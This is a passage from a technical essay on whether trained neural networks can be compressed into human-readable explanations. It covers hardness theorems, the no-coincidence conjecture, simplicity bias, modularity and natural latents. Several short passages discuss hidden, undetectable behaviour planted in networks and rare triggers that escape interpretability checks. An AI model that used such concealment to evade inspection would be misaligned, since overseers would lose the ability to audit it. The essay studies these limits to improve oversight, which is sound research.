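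Considering only realistic inputs doesn't guarantee that explanations are easy to find. Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024) proved in *Hard to Explain* that when a model comes with a detector for inputs outside its distribution, the difficulty of explaining its decisions can depend heavily on how expressive that distribution is. The distribution of human language is presumably very expressive.

### Why trained networks might be easier

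Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a neural network can contain hidden behaviour that no efficient inspection can find. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, give this worst case as one reason networks have resisted theoretical analysis. There are two main arguments that ordinary training would not produce such a network, or would at least leave a way to read it.

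Gradient descent has trouble learning functions that look random. The standard example is a large parity. Suppose a network sees 100 bits, and the correct output is 1 if an odd number of a particular 50 of them are 1. There are about 10²⁹ ways to choose those 50 bits. A network that uses only 49 of the 50 relevant bits is correct on exactly half of all random inputs, no better than guessing, so gradient descent has no slope to follow.

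But this depends on the data. If each bit is 1 only once in a hundred times, a network that has found 49 of the 50 bits is right 99% of the time, and each bit it finds helps a little. Ordinary text mixes easy cases with hard ones, so a network may be able to learn functions from it gradually that it couldn't learn from random examples. The argument also concerns which functions a network learns, whereas the difficulty of reading the network depends on how its weights compute them, and even a simple function can be computed in a tangled way. Nor do the limits of gradient descent apply if someone has altered the weights by hand.

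The other argument is Rimsky's guess that an earlier checkpoint may be readable even if the final one is not. The Alignment Research Center has made a version of this idea central to its plans. Because finished weights could in principle be unreadable, it wants to monitor training and record each new structure as it forms. Its *Competing with sampling* describes an explaining algorithm that runs alongside the training algorithm, has access to the same random choices and takes about as long, which would roughly double the compute needed for training.

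A network's training history can contain information that is very hard to recover from its weights. Suppose a training procedure tries many random settings and keeps one whose average output is, purely by chance, far from what its structure would suggest. Someone who watched the procedure knows this, but someone who receives only the weights has no short way to verify it.

However, a readable early checkpoint shows only what the network did at that stage. If the network changes later, someone must follow every change that matters, and each small update may affect many computations. The Alignment Research Center's researcher says the organisation doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial case of turning structure into a usable explanation. Its most concrete results concern networks with random weights, and it has made partial progress on two-layer networks with only the second layer trained.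 Neither this argument nor the one about parities is a theorem about language models.

The explanations it seeks would also differ from Rimsky's graph. They could be as long as the network and just as unreadable to people, because their purpose is to help an algorithm estimate how often the network does something dangerous. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each of which holds on one input in a million. Random sampling would take about 10¹⁸ inputs to find a single case. Someone who knew the three conditions could estimate the probability of each separately, using about three million inputs in total, and multiply the results. This works only if the conditions are independent, which is hard to establish.

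### Does every striking behaviour have an explanation?

The hope behind this programme is that a network never does anything very surprising without a reason. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed a similar principle for mathematics. If the digit 3 made up 11% of the digits of π instead of 10%, for example, he would expect an explanation to exist, even if nobody had found a proof. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) turns this into a precise conjecture about circuits, here meaning networks of logic gates.

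These circuits are reversible, meaning you can always work out the input from the output. Each takes and returns 3n bits. The surprising property, P, is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

With n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaved like a random shuffle, each of them would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros, so one would expect around 1,024 cases. The chance of none at all is about e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or less than 1 in 10⁴⁴⁴. In general it is

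(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ)

Some circuits have the property, but for a reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns an input ending in zeros into an output ending in ones.

The conjecture is that there is an efficient checking program that reads a circuit and a proposed explanation, and meets two conditions:

- For every circuit with property P, the program accepts some explanation whose length is at most a fixed power of the circuit's size.
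- For 99% of random circuits, it accepts no explanation at all.

If the 99% were 100%, the program would never accept a false claim, and the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists think is false. The weaker version lets the program accept good evidence in place of proof, as long as it rarely accepts a false claim about a random circuit.

The conjecture is only about whether a short explanation exists. If someone has scrambled a simple circuit beyond recognition, a record of how they did it might serve as the explanation, but the conjecture doesn't imply that anyone else could find that explanation. The Alignment Research Center's "train and explain" approach is a separate attempt to address the problem of finding explanations.

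The conjecture appears to be open as of late 2026. The Alignment Research Center suspects that if it is true, the standard axioms of mathematics can't prove it, because a proof would have to rule out circuits that have the property by chance. A checking program could still work without such a proof. *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture*, a 2025 follow-up post, proves that a weak form of the conjecture implies much stronger ones under an extra assumption.

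Dunbar and Aaronson have taken a first step toward a version for neural networks. They needed random networks whose outputs on different inputs are nearly independent, since otherwise a pattern that looks surprising might not be. They showed that very wide, deep networks with a standard choice of random weights have this property exactly when the neurons' activation function is nonlinear and averages zero on normally distributed inputs. ReLU doesn't average zero, but it does after subtracting about 0.4 from its output. The surprising property would then be that no input in a chosen set makes every output negative.

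Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether the conjecture is true. They say that if it is true and there is an accurate checking program, that would be evidence that rare behaviours leave detectable structure. If it is false, they would expect AI models to contain inscrutable circuits. The second inference seems less secure. The conjecture covers every circuit with the property, so a few artificial exceptions would refute it, and training might never produce anything like them.

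### What researchers can guarantee today

Hadad and colleagues have found circuits that provably match a network over a continuous range of inputs. They join the full network and a candidate circuit into one network with a shared input. A verification program then tries to prove that the two outputs stay within a set tolerance of each other for every input in a small region around chosen examples. They start with the whole network and try removing one component at a time, keeping each removal only if the proof succeeds.

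They tested this on four small image networks and compared it with the usual approach, which checks the circuit only on the examples themselves. Each circuit in the table covers three images and the small regions around them.

| Task | Components in the network | Circuit size, usual approach | Circuit size, with proof | Usual circuits that held across the region | Time with proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
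| Aircraft taxiing | 8 filters | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19% | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 29.6 | 28% | 17 minutes |
| Small photographs | 72 filters | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |

The usual approach took less than a second per circuit, but most of its circuits matched the network on the examples and failed elsewhere in the region. Circuits with a guarantee had at most about three more components on average. In a further experiment, the team required the circuit to keep working for any values of the removed components within a given region. Finding each circuit in the photograph network then took about 90 minutes.

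On the digit network, they also found lower limits on circuit size. Under conditions that ensure adding neurons never breaks a working circuit, if removing a certain group of neurons breaks the network, every working circuit must contain at least one neuron from that group. The lower limit is the size of the smallest set that includes a neuron from every such group found so far. In some runs, the one-at-a-time search found a circuit of exactly that size, so this simple method had found the smallest possible circuit despite the worst-case theorems. But these results were for single images in a network of 31 neurons.

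Guaranteeing a circuit's behavior over a larger region takes more neurons and more computing time. When Hadad and colleagues widened the allowed change in each pixel from 0.01 to 0.05 for the digit network, the average circuit grew from 15.8 neurons to 28.8, almost the entire network, and the time nearly tripled. The original circuits were therefore small in large part because the guarantee covered very few inputs.

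The other limit is network size. Finding a circuit in the digit network took about 20 seconds per neuron. GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, has 36,864 MLP neurons, so at that rate one circuit would take more than eight days. The actual time would be far longer, because each proof covers the whole network and exact verification is NP-hard. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verification methods are still limited for state-of-the-art models.

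## Does training favour simple and modular solutions?

The hardness theorems cover every network someone could construct, but training produces only some of them. Rimsky expects the trained ones to be easier cases, partly because greedy training favours algorithms whose pieces each help on their own. Theorists have proved a version of this for small networks.

### Learning one piece at a time

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, compared two functions whose inputs are each +1 or −1:

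x₁x₂x₃ and x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

The single product is a small parity, because it equals −1 exactly when an odd number of the three inputs are −1. Abbe and colleagues call the sum a staircase. In both cases the network receives d inputs and has to learn which three matter.

Suppose there are 100 inputs, set by independent coin tosses. Multiplying the staircase by x₁ and averaging over all settings of the inputs gives 1. The same average for any other single input is 0, so the gradient points towards x₁. Once some neurons respond to x₁, the network can start to learn products of x₁ with one other input. Of these 99 products, only x₁x₂ is correlated with the target. Of the 98 products that add one more input to x₁x₂, only x₁x₂x₃ is correlated with it. A learner that worked this way would have to consider 100 + 99 + 98 = 297 candidates to find these three terms.

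The product x₁x₂x₃ on its own is uncorrelated with any single input or any pair, because x₃ is equally likely to be +1 or −1 whatever the other two are. The learner has to find all three inputs together, and there are 161,700 possible triples.

Gradient descent shows the same gap, although it does not work through a list. Random starting weights give the network a very faint correlation with the right triple, so the slope is tiny but not zero. In *SGD learning on neural networks*, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023) estimate that finding k inputs at once takes about d^(k−1) steps. They define the leap of a function as the largest number of new inputs that any term introduces, when the terms are put in the order that makes this number smallest. The table ignores constant and logarithmic factors.

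| Target | Leap | Training steps | With 100 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | 1 | d | 100 |
| x₁x₂x₃ | 3 | d² | 10,000 |
| x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 3 | d² | 10,000 |
| x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 6 | d⁵ | 10 billion |

A network learns a product of six inputs about a million times faster if the target function also contains the product of the first three. In simulations where the network had to learn larger groups of new inputs at once, the loss plateaued until the network found the next group, then dropped.

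The general rule is a conjecture. Abbe and colleagues proved a version of it for two-layer networks with normally distributed inputs, trained one layer at a time under further technical restrictions. The rule also has rare exceptions. The function x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₄ is a staircase, but it stays the same if input 1 is swapped with input 2 and input 3 with input 4. In the idealised version of training that Abbe and colleagues analyse, this symmetry prevents the network from distinguishing x₁x₃ from x₂x₃. Almost any change to the coefficients removes the problem.

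Language models also seem to learn simpler component tasks before the tasks that combine them. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites a study of language-model checkpoints that found this order.

These results support Rimsky's premise about greedy training, but they concern the order in which a network learns parts of a function. They don't show that the network keeps those parts in separate places. All three terms of the staircase contain x₁, and the same neurons could compute all of them.

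### Simple functions take up more room

Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks to compute simple functions. Some of it is present before training starts. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) studied networks with random weights, seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. Seven inputs have 128 combinations, so a string of 128 bits describes the whole function, and there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) such strings. Nearly all of them have no pattern. But the functions that random networks computed most often all had low Lempel–Ziv complexity, a measure related to zip compression that counts the new substrings that appear as one reads through the string.

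Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, describe the bias with a formula. If K(f) is the complexity of a function f, the probability that a random network computes f is at most roughly

P(f) ≈ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

where a and b are constants. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a function that fills a large share of the space of weights takes few bits to specify.

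The bias towards simple functions has to be very strong to matter, because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. Mingard and colleagues showed this by changing the spread of the random weights in a type of network where a wider spread weakens the bias. With the standard spread, the bias cancelled the exponential growth in the number of functions, so a random network was about equally likely to have any level of complexity. With eight times the spread, each of the simplest functions was still about 10²⁵ times likelier than the average function, but most random networks computed complex functions because there were so many more of them.

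The researchers then trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 input combinations and tested them on the rest. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training half perfectly, and a learner that picked one at random would do no better than chance on the other half. Networks with the standard spread did much better than those with the wide spread on simple targets, but both did badly on very complex ones.

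Greedy training may have little to do with this. An earlier version of the work, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), compared trained networks with random networks that happened to fit the same data. The two groups computed the same functions with roughly the same probabilities. That points to another of Rimsky's reasons, that the architecture makes some functions much more likely than others.

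*Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) notes that researchers use several definitions of "simple" that are not equivalent. One is that the output varies slowly as the input changes. Another concerns the order of learning, as in experiments described in *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), where early progress in training matched what a simple linear classifier could achieve.

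All of these definitions apply to the function a network computes, not to its wiring. For example, the function represented by a string of 128 zeros is as simple as a function can be, but a ten-layer network could compute it by calculating several complicated quantities that cancel out at the end.

### More data pays for more complex features

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, use the two-part code to predict when a network will give up a simple feature for a complex one. With N training examples, the cost of relying on a feature is

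bits to describe the rule + N × extra bits per example

where the extra bits measure how much worse the rule predicts than the best possible one. Suppose a crude rule takes 100 bits to describe and wastes half a bit per example, while a better rule takes 1,100 bits and wastes a tenth of a bit. With 1,000 examples, the crude rule costs 600 bits and the better one 1,200. With 10,000 examples, the costs are 5,100 and 2,100. The better rule starts to pay for itself at 2,500 examples.

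Marty and colleagues tested this by training networks to classify handwritten digits as smaller or greater than 5. The digit's colour was an easy but unreliable clue. In some versions, a small watermark at the edge of the picture was an excellent clue, but using it meant memorising many patterns. As the number of training examples grew, networks switched from colour to shape when those two clues competed, and from shape to the watermark when those two competed. Across all the settings, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

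The agreement is less surprising given how the team measured simplicity. They estimated the complexity of each rule with the prequential method, based on how many examples the network needed to learn that feature by itself. A "simple" feature is therefore one that this kind of network learns quickly, so the result partly restates that networks use what they learn quickly. The networks also switched gradually, while the theory predicts a sudden change.

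If the account is right, simplicity bias does little to limit complexity in a large language model. Over 10 trillion tokens, a feature that saves a millionth of a bit per token can justify up to 10 million bits of description. The hidden behaviour discussed earlier justifies only 20 bits over 2 billion tokens, but 100,000 bits over 10 trillion. Later Pythia checkpoints needed finer rounding, which supports the same conclusion.

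A strong bias towards simple functions can also prevent learning. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) reports that other researchers have built noisy data sets that transformers fail to learn for this reason.

### A sparse graph always exists

A separate line of theory starts from the task instead of the training. In the position paper *A Theory of Deep Learning Must Include Compositional Sparsity*, Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025) call a function of d inputs compositionally sparse if it can be built from smaller functions that each have only a few inputs, and the number of these smaller functions is at most some fixed power of d. They prove that every efficiently computable function has this property.

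*Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation* (Poggio, 2025) gives a short version of the argument. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, reads and writes symbols on a tape, one cell at a time. We can draw the tape as a row of nodes and add a new row below it for each step. Each cell's contents depend only on a few neighbouring cells in the row above, much as in the cellular automata described earlier. A program that runs for 1,000 steps on 1,000 cells therefore becomes a graph of about a million nodes, with around three inputs each.

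To approximate a compositionally sparse function of d inputs to within ε, a deep network laid out like the function's computational graph needs around dε^(−2) parameters, while a network with one hidden layer may need around ε^(−d). With ten inputs and an error of 0.1, that is 1,000 parameters for the deep network and 10 billion for the other, ignoring constant factors.

The compositional sparsity theorem applies to every efficient program, including ciphers. A program that encrypts its input has a graph with three inputs per node, but nobody can read it. A trained network's own arithmetic is already such a graph, with one or two inputs per step. The theorem guarantees that each node is small, but the graph may have far too many nodes, and people may be unable to interpret them.

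The theorem also does not mean that training will find the graph. Danhofer and colleagues cite a 1986 result that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can learn every small circuit from examples of its inputs and outputs. Some kinds of function, including staircases, are easier to learn. Learning is also possible if the data include examples of every intermediate step. There is evidence that gradient descent can identify which inputs matter, but it is not known whether it can discover the intermediate functions without extra help.

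The graph is also far from unique. One can multiply eight numbers two at a time in 135,135 ways, counting x₁x₂ and x₂x₁ as the same. Each gives a graph with seven nodes and two inputs per node. Danhofer and colleagues list which decomposition a network would learn as another open question.

*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) proposes using compression to choose among faithful decompositions, preferring the one that gives the most concise explanation. Its example is a model that identifies animals and their colours. The model's wiring mixes the two tasks, but it could be rewired to separate them without changing any output. Choosing the most concise explanation would not settle the eight-number example, where all the graphs are the same size. A rewired model that matches only the original's outputs may also misdescribe the original's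 internal steps.

### Skills as discrete units

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud and colleagues, 2023) proposes a different kind of part: discrete chunks of knowledge and skill, called quanta. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) summarises two further assumptions: networks learn the most useful quanta first, and how often they use each one falls off as a power law down that order.

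These assumptions would explain why loss falls smoothly as models grow, even if each skill arrives suddenly. Suppose lacking the kth most common skill adds loss in proportion to 1/k². After a network has learned the n most common skills, the avoidable loss that remains is proportional to about 1/n. Going from 100 skills to 1,000 cuts this loss to a tenth, but skill number 1,001 removes only about 0.1% of what remains, which is too little to notice in the average.

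There is some evidence for hidden jumps. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* cites a 2026 study that divided a language model's loss by groups of examples and found breakthroughs that were not visible in the average. The details of the scaling model are less well supported. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that it accurately predicts how loss falls with the number of parameters, but usually underestimates how quickly loss falls with the number of training steps. The paper proposes a rival "domino" model, in which the network learns skills in sequence, each starting once the previous one is finished.

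Even if a network learns a skill all at once, the weights that carry it out may be spread across the network. In *On the Creation of Narrow AI* (2025), Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark studied how to make small specialised models, either by training them from scratch or by pruning unwanted skills from larger ones. On an artificial task in which some skills build on others, they sometimes had to train a network on a broad range of problems before it could learn a narrow one, as the staircase results would suggest. They also found that, after ordinary training, skills often did not correspond exactly to any set of components that could be pruned, though adding a penalty during further training improved the match.

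### Many small rules in place of one method

Greedy learning can also give a network too many parts. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) looked at arithmetic in Llama 3 and several other language models and found many neurons that each apply a rough rule, but no single procedure like the one people learn at school. A neuron might respond when the answer lies in a certain range, or when it leaves a certain remainder when divided by a given number. Each neuron raises the probability of the answers that fit its rule. For 131 + 47, one neuron might raise the probability of answers from 170 to 179 and another that of answers ending in 8, and only 178 fits both rules.

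One would expect this from a learner that keeps any piece that helps. Each rule improves the predictions a little on its own, and the researchers found that such rules already accounted for most of a model's arithmetic accuracy early in training. The rules are fairly easy to understand one at a time, but a list of them is much longer than the addition algorithm and fails where the rules leave gaps. The transformers that predicted rule 54 by tracking shapes had a similar description, so in these cases greedy training produces separable parts but not a short graph.

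The small network that learned addition modulo 113 found one compact method, but it was trained only on that task, whereas sums are a tiny part of a language model's training data.

### Modular wiring is rare

Biologists had asked a similar question about evolution, which is also greedy. In *Spontaneous Evolution of Modularity and Network Motifs* (2005), Kashtan and Alon evolved small logic circuits on a computer. In one task, a circuit had to check whether exactly one of x and y was true, and also exactly one of z and w. This task has two separate halves, but when the goal stayed fixed, evolution usually produced circuits that did not handle them separately. When the goal alternated every 20 generations between "both halves must be true" and "at least one half must be true", the circuits developed a separate module for each half, because a modular circuit could adapt by changing only the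 part that combined them.

Clune, Mouret and Lipson found another cause in *The Evolutionary Origins of Modularity* (2013). They kept the goal fixed but penalised the evolving networks for each connection, and modules appeared. In both cases, something besides good performance had to favour modularity. Training on text may resemble the changing goals, since different passages need different combinations of the same skills, but it mixes all the passages together. Training can imitate the connection penalty by penalising or pruning weights, as Patil, Michael and Dovrolis did in *Neural Sculpting* to recover the structure of small modular tasks.

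In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) show how unlikely a network is to develop modular wiring by itself. They gave a network four inputs and four outputs, with each output depending on only one input. The ideal network would have four separate channels. But a network can also mix the inputs in its early layers and unmix them later, and there are vastly more ways to do that. Ordinary training produced mixed solutions. Simplicity bias doesn't help here, because the mixed and separate networks compute the same function.

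The team then added random noise to the neurons during training. Noise that grew with a neuron's activity produced four clean channels, while noise of a constant size made no difference. The growing noise disrupts mixed networks because their outputs depend on irrelevant signals that have to cancel exactly. Switching off 5% of the neurons at random, a common technique called dropout, also led to modular wiring.

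A penalty with no randomness worked as well. For each neuron, it multiplies the square of the outgoing weights by the square of the neuron's activity. The usual L2 penalty, which depends only on the squared weights, had no such effect, because rotating the signals into a mixture doesn't change the sum of those squares.

Even with the right penalty, the network needed enough data to show that each output did not depend on three of the inputs. Qian and colleagues found that the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the number of channels, roughly as D × m^D for D channels, if one channel alone needs m examples. With m = 10, four channels need about 40,000 examples and eight need 800 million. A learner with the separation built in would need only about ten. Very strong noise also made the predictions worse. These networks had 32 neurons per layer, so the figures may not apply to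 language models, where the parts of a task are less cleanly separated and less evenly matched.

Kumar, Clune and colleagues give a more visual example of bad wiring in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025). They used small networks that draw a picture by calculating the colour at each position. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors evolved pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. The researchers trained networks of the same layout with gradient descent to draw the same pictures, and the outputs were nearly identical. In the evolved network for a skull, changing a single weight could alter one meaningful feature, such as how far the mouth was open. Changes to the trained network tended to distort the picture in ways that made no sense.

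They call the trained network's wiring a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means that the network handles one regularity, such as the symmetry of a face, in several unconnected pieces, and "entangled" means that things that ought to be independent affect one another. The comparison is strong evidence that networks with matching outputs can have very different internal structures. It is weaker evidence about language models, because each trained network had only one picture to reproduce. Training therefore put little pressure on it to learn that faces are symmetrical, whereas a language model has to reuse what it learns across an enormous range of texts.

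Ordinary training can undo a good solution. In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) started with small networks, some built by hand, that solve a task exactly. The tasks were simple formal languages, such as strings with equal numbers of a's and b's, or correctly matched brackets. They then trained the networks further by gradient descent with no penalty, an L2 penalty or an L1 penalty (which grows with the absolute size of the weights). The table gives the approximate number of bits needed to write down the weights.

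| Language | Exact network | No penalty | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a's, then as many b's | 274 | 5,524 | 5,854 | 5,610 |
| a's, then as many b's, then as many c's | 599 | 20,043 | 20,541 | 19,909 |
| Matched brackets | 148 | 4,876 | 5,138 | 4,874 |

All nine networks also made slightly worse predictions than before on a thorough test. A small weight can still take many bits to write. For example, 0.02234 is 1,117/50,000 as a fraction, which takes far more bits than 1/10, but L1 and L2 penalise it less than 0.1.

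Training damaged the networks less than the growth in the table suggests. Gradient descent changes every weight slightly, and much of the extra length is probably trailing digits that rounding could remove. The final test losses were between 0.1% and 5% above the best possible, so most of the networks still computed nearly the right function.

Abudy and colleagues also tried minimising the combined description length of the network and the data, which kept the exact networks intact or made them shorter. Gradient descent cannot do this because the number of bits in a fraction does not change smoothly, so they used a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes and keeps the best results but is practical only for very small networks. The shortest solution was not always right. For a miniature version of English, the search shortened a hand-built network from 870 bits to 414, but the new network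 gave zero probability to a symbol that the grammar allows.

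## How do the data and existing human concepts make compression easier?

Two of Rimsky's reasons for optimism apply even when training leaves a network's wiring tangled: we know the training data, and we can use existing human concepts. Knowing the data helps because a description only has to be accurate on the inputs that matter, though someone has to decide which inputs those are.

### Keeping the directions that a block uses

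Rimsky's procedure compresses each block of a transformer, such as an attention head, as a separate channel. This saves space if the block responds to only a few directions in the residual stream. A linear approximation of a block with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs is a table of a million numbers. But if 20 input directions account for nearly all of the block's output, 40,000 numbers are enough, because each direction takes 1,000 numbers to describe and the output it produces takes another 1,000.

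One way to find those directions is to use the Jacobian, J, a table of how fast each output changes with each input. A small step δ changes the output by about Jδ, and the squared size of that change is δᵀJᵀJδ, where ᵀ means swapping rows and columns. Averaging JᵀJ over the training data gives a matrix whose top eigenvectors are the directions in which a step of fixed size changes the output most.

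Inputs may vary much more in some directions than in others, so it makes sense to whiten them first, which means transforming them so that they are uncorrelated and each have variance 1. After whitening, the top eigenvectors are the directions to keep. Each eigenvalue equals the output variance its direction contributes if the block is linear, but is only a guide to it if the block is nonlinear, because slopes only describe how the block responds to small steps.

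Suppose a block calculates y = a + 10b, where a and b are uncorrelated and have variances of 1 and 0.0001 in the training data. Multiplying b by 10 multiplies its variance by 100, so b contributes 0.01 to a total output variance of 1.01. The shorter description "y = a" omits about 1% of the variance. If b's variance rises to 1 on other data, b contributes 100 of a total of 101, and the same description omits about 99%.

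| Variance of b | b's share of the input variance | Output variance lost by dropping b |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.01% | 1% |
| 0.04 | 4% | 80% |
| 1 | 50% | 99% |

(With a single output, the eigenvector method would keep the combination a + 10b and lose nothing. If the block sends a and 10b to separate outputs and the method may keep only one direction, it has to drop one of them, and the percentages are the same.)

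The middle row shows how this differs from principal component analysis, a standard way to shorten activations. That method ranks directions by their own variance, so it would keep a and lose 80% of the output. Rimsky's approach accounts for what the block does with its input, so each block gets its own list of important directions.

Neither method can detect a direction that matters only on inputs missing from the data. For example, a neuron might fire only when b exceeds 1. That threshold is 100 standard deviations from the average in the training data, so the neuron's slope is zero on every example and it adds nothing to JᵀJ. A behaviour with an unusual trigger could work this way.

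### Simplified models that fail on new inputs

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, found this kind of failure in two-layer transformers. They trained the models on strings of correctly matched brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting, then tested them on predicting closing brackets whose partners were at least ten positions back. The models were almost always right, even on new arrangements of brackets, but their accuracy fell to about 75% when the nesting was deeper than in training.

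The models seemed to use a method that people can follow. The first attention layer computes how deeply each bracket is nested, and the second uses that depth to find the most recent unmatched bracket. The researchers simplified the second layer by keeping only the strongest directions in the vectors that determine where it attends, as measured on 1,000 training strings.

A simplified model with just four dimensions made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements, but often disagreed with it on new ones, where the original was still almost always right. A version with eight dimensions did poorly at depths of 11 and 12 in some cases that the original got right. The strongest directions seem to capture coarse facts, such as whether the depth is odd or even, while the original also relies on finer distinctions.

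Another simplification had the opposite fault and overstated the original model's ability. Friedman and colleagues made the second layer attend only to the highest-scoring bracket. The simplified model matched the original on everything except deeper nesting, where it did slightly better.

A further test used four-layer models trained to complete Java code. With simplified attention heads, the models matched their original predictions less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was largest when a model had to repeat a name from earlier in the code. Simplifying one head reduced agreement with the original model on these names to 75% in Java and to as low as 61% in the other languages. Agreement was not clearly worse on Java code with deeper nesting, possibly because the surrounding code gives other clues about which bracket comes next.

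Friedman and colleagues chose directions by their variance. Choosing them by their effect on the output might have kept more of what mattered, but that effect would still have been measured on the training data. Friedman and colleagues suggest that including unfamiliar inputs when building the simplification might narrow some gaps. This may not be enough, because a network can represent an important feature weakly. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) gives an example in which two principal components preserved an easy feature perfectly, but accuracy on a harder one stayed at chance until the researchers kept at least four.

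These were small models, and Friedman and colleagues simplified one component at a time. Simplifying a whole circuit could produce larger errors.

### Human concepts as a shared codebook

Human concepts can shorten the description of a network, much as a shared codebook lets two people send short code numbers in place of long messages. Writing down a direction in a 1,000-dimensional residual stream takes 16,000 bits at 16 bits per number. If the reader knows 50,000 concepts, naming one of them takes about 16 bits.

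A reader can tell from a feature's name roughly when the feature will be active, which may be enough to follow the graph. The name does not specify the feature's direction, so nobody could rebuild the network from it. Exceptions make the description longer, as errors do in a two-part code. If a feature labelled "cars" also responds to vans and some dogs, a faithful description has to mention them.

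The codebook helps only if the network's features are close to human concepts. John Wentworth's *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* gives a general reason to expect this. The hypothesis is that for most physical systems, a short summary contains everything that matters far away from the system. For example, a litre of gas contains an enormous number of molecules, but its temperature and a few other quantities are enough for most predictions about its surroundings. Under the hypothesis, these summaries are also the concepts people typically use, and many different kinds of mind will learn approximately the same ones.

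Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a result about when one mind's concepts must be present in another's. They imagine two ideal reasoners, Alice and Bob, who observe two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each has a latent variable, which is a quantity that they do not observe directly but use to explain what they see. The theorem assumes that:

- Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to everything they might observe in X₁ and X₂.
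- Each one's latent variable explains the whole connection between the two parts, so that anyone who knows it learns nothing more about X₂ from X₁.

Alice can then be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses, if and only if she can determine hers from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent that meets this condition and explains the whole connection between X₁ and X₂ a natural latent. Their standard example is temperature. You can measure the same temperature in either of two distant chunks of a gas in equilibrium, and once you know it, you learn nothing about one chunk from the details of the other.

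Bob's latent explains the whole connection between X₁ and X₂, so it must contain any information they share. Alice's latent can be read from either part, so it is shared information and Bob's latent must contain it. For the converse, Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent, because X₁ trivially explains its own connection with X₂. Alice's latent is then a function of his only if X₁ determines it. The same argument applies to X₂.

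If the theorem's conditions hold only approximately, its conclusion still holds approximately. In one example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes the majority result in each. The two majorities nearly always agree unless the bias is very close to one half. On average, knowing one batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the other's majority. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

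Natural latents do not always exist. For example, the heights of fathers and sons are correlated, but no single fact that explains the correlation can be worked out exactly from each height on its own. The theorem also does not guarantee that the translation will be easy to compute. If Bob's latent were an encrypted copy of X₁, it would still determine Alice's latent, but she would need the key to work hers out from his. Wentworth and Lorell expect systems with limited bandwidth to favour natural latents because they are the smallest variables that explain the connection. This is plausible for trained networks, but the theorem does not prove it.

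Human navigation provides some counterevidence. In the discussion of *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, one commenter describes traditional Polynesian navigators, who track a voyage by imagining how a third island moves relative to the stars. Some Western anthropologists thought this island was an emergency refuge, although it is sometimes entirely imaginary. The navigators also had great difficulty understanding Western maps. Both groups had human brains and sailed real oceans, but their tools and tasks led them to different concepts.

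Wentworth replies to such objections that minds need not share all their abstractions. People who have never seen snow, for example, have no use for a concept of it. But he claims that natural abstractions are separate, with none arbitrarily close to another, so two people who both have a concept of snow must have the same one. As evidence, he points out that people can learn a word from a few examples, which would be impossible if countless slightly different meanings fitted those examples. This argument seems more convincing for snow or trees than for justice, which another commenter expects to depend on human instincts and their evolutionary history.

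Another reason to expect language models to learn human concepts, whether or not the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, is that people wrote most of their training text. A model that predicts English well has to track distinctions that English speakers make.

### Do different networks learn the same concepts?

If many networks trained in different ways represented the world alike, it would be easier to believe that they also share concepts with people. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They compared language models with vision models on 1,024 pictures and captions from Wikipedia. For each picture, they used the vision model to find the ten most similar pictures and the language model to find the ten captions most similar to its own, then counted how many of those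 captions belonged to those pictures.

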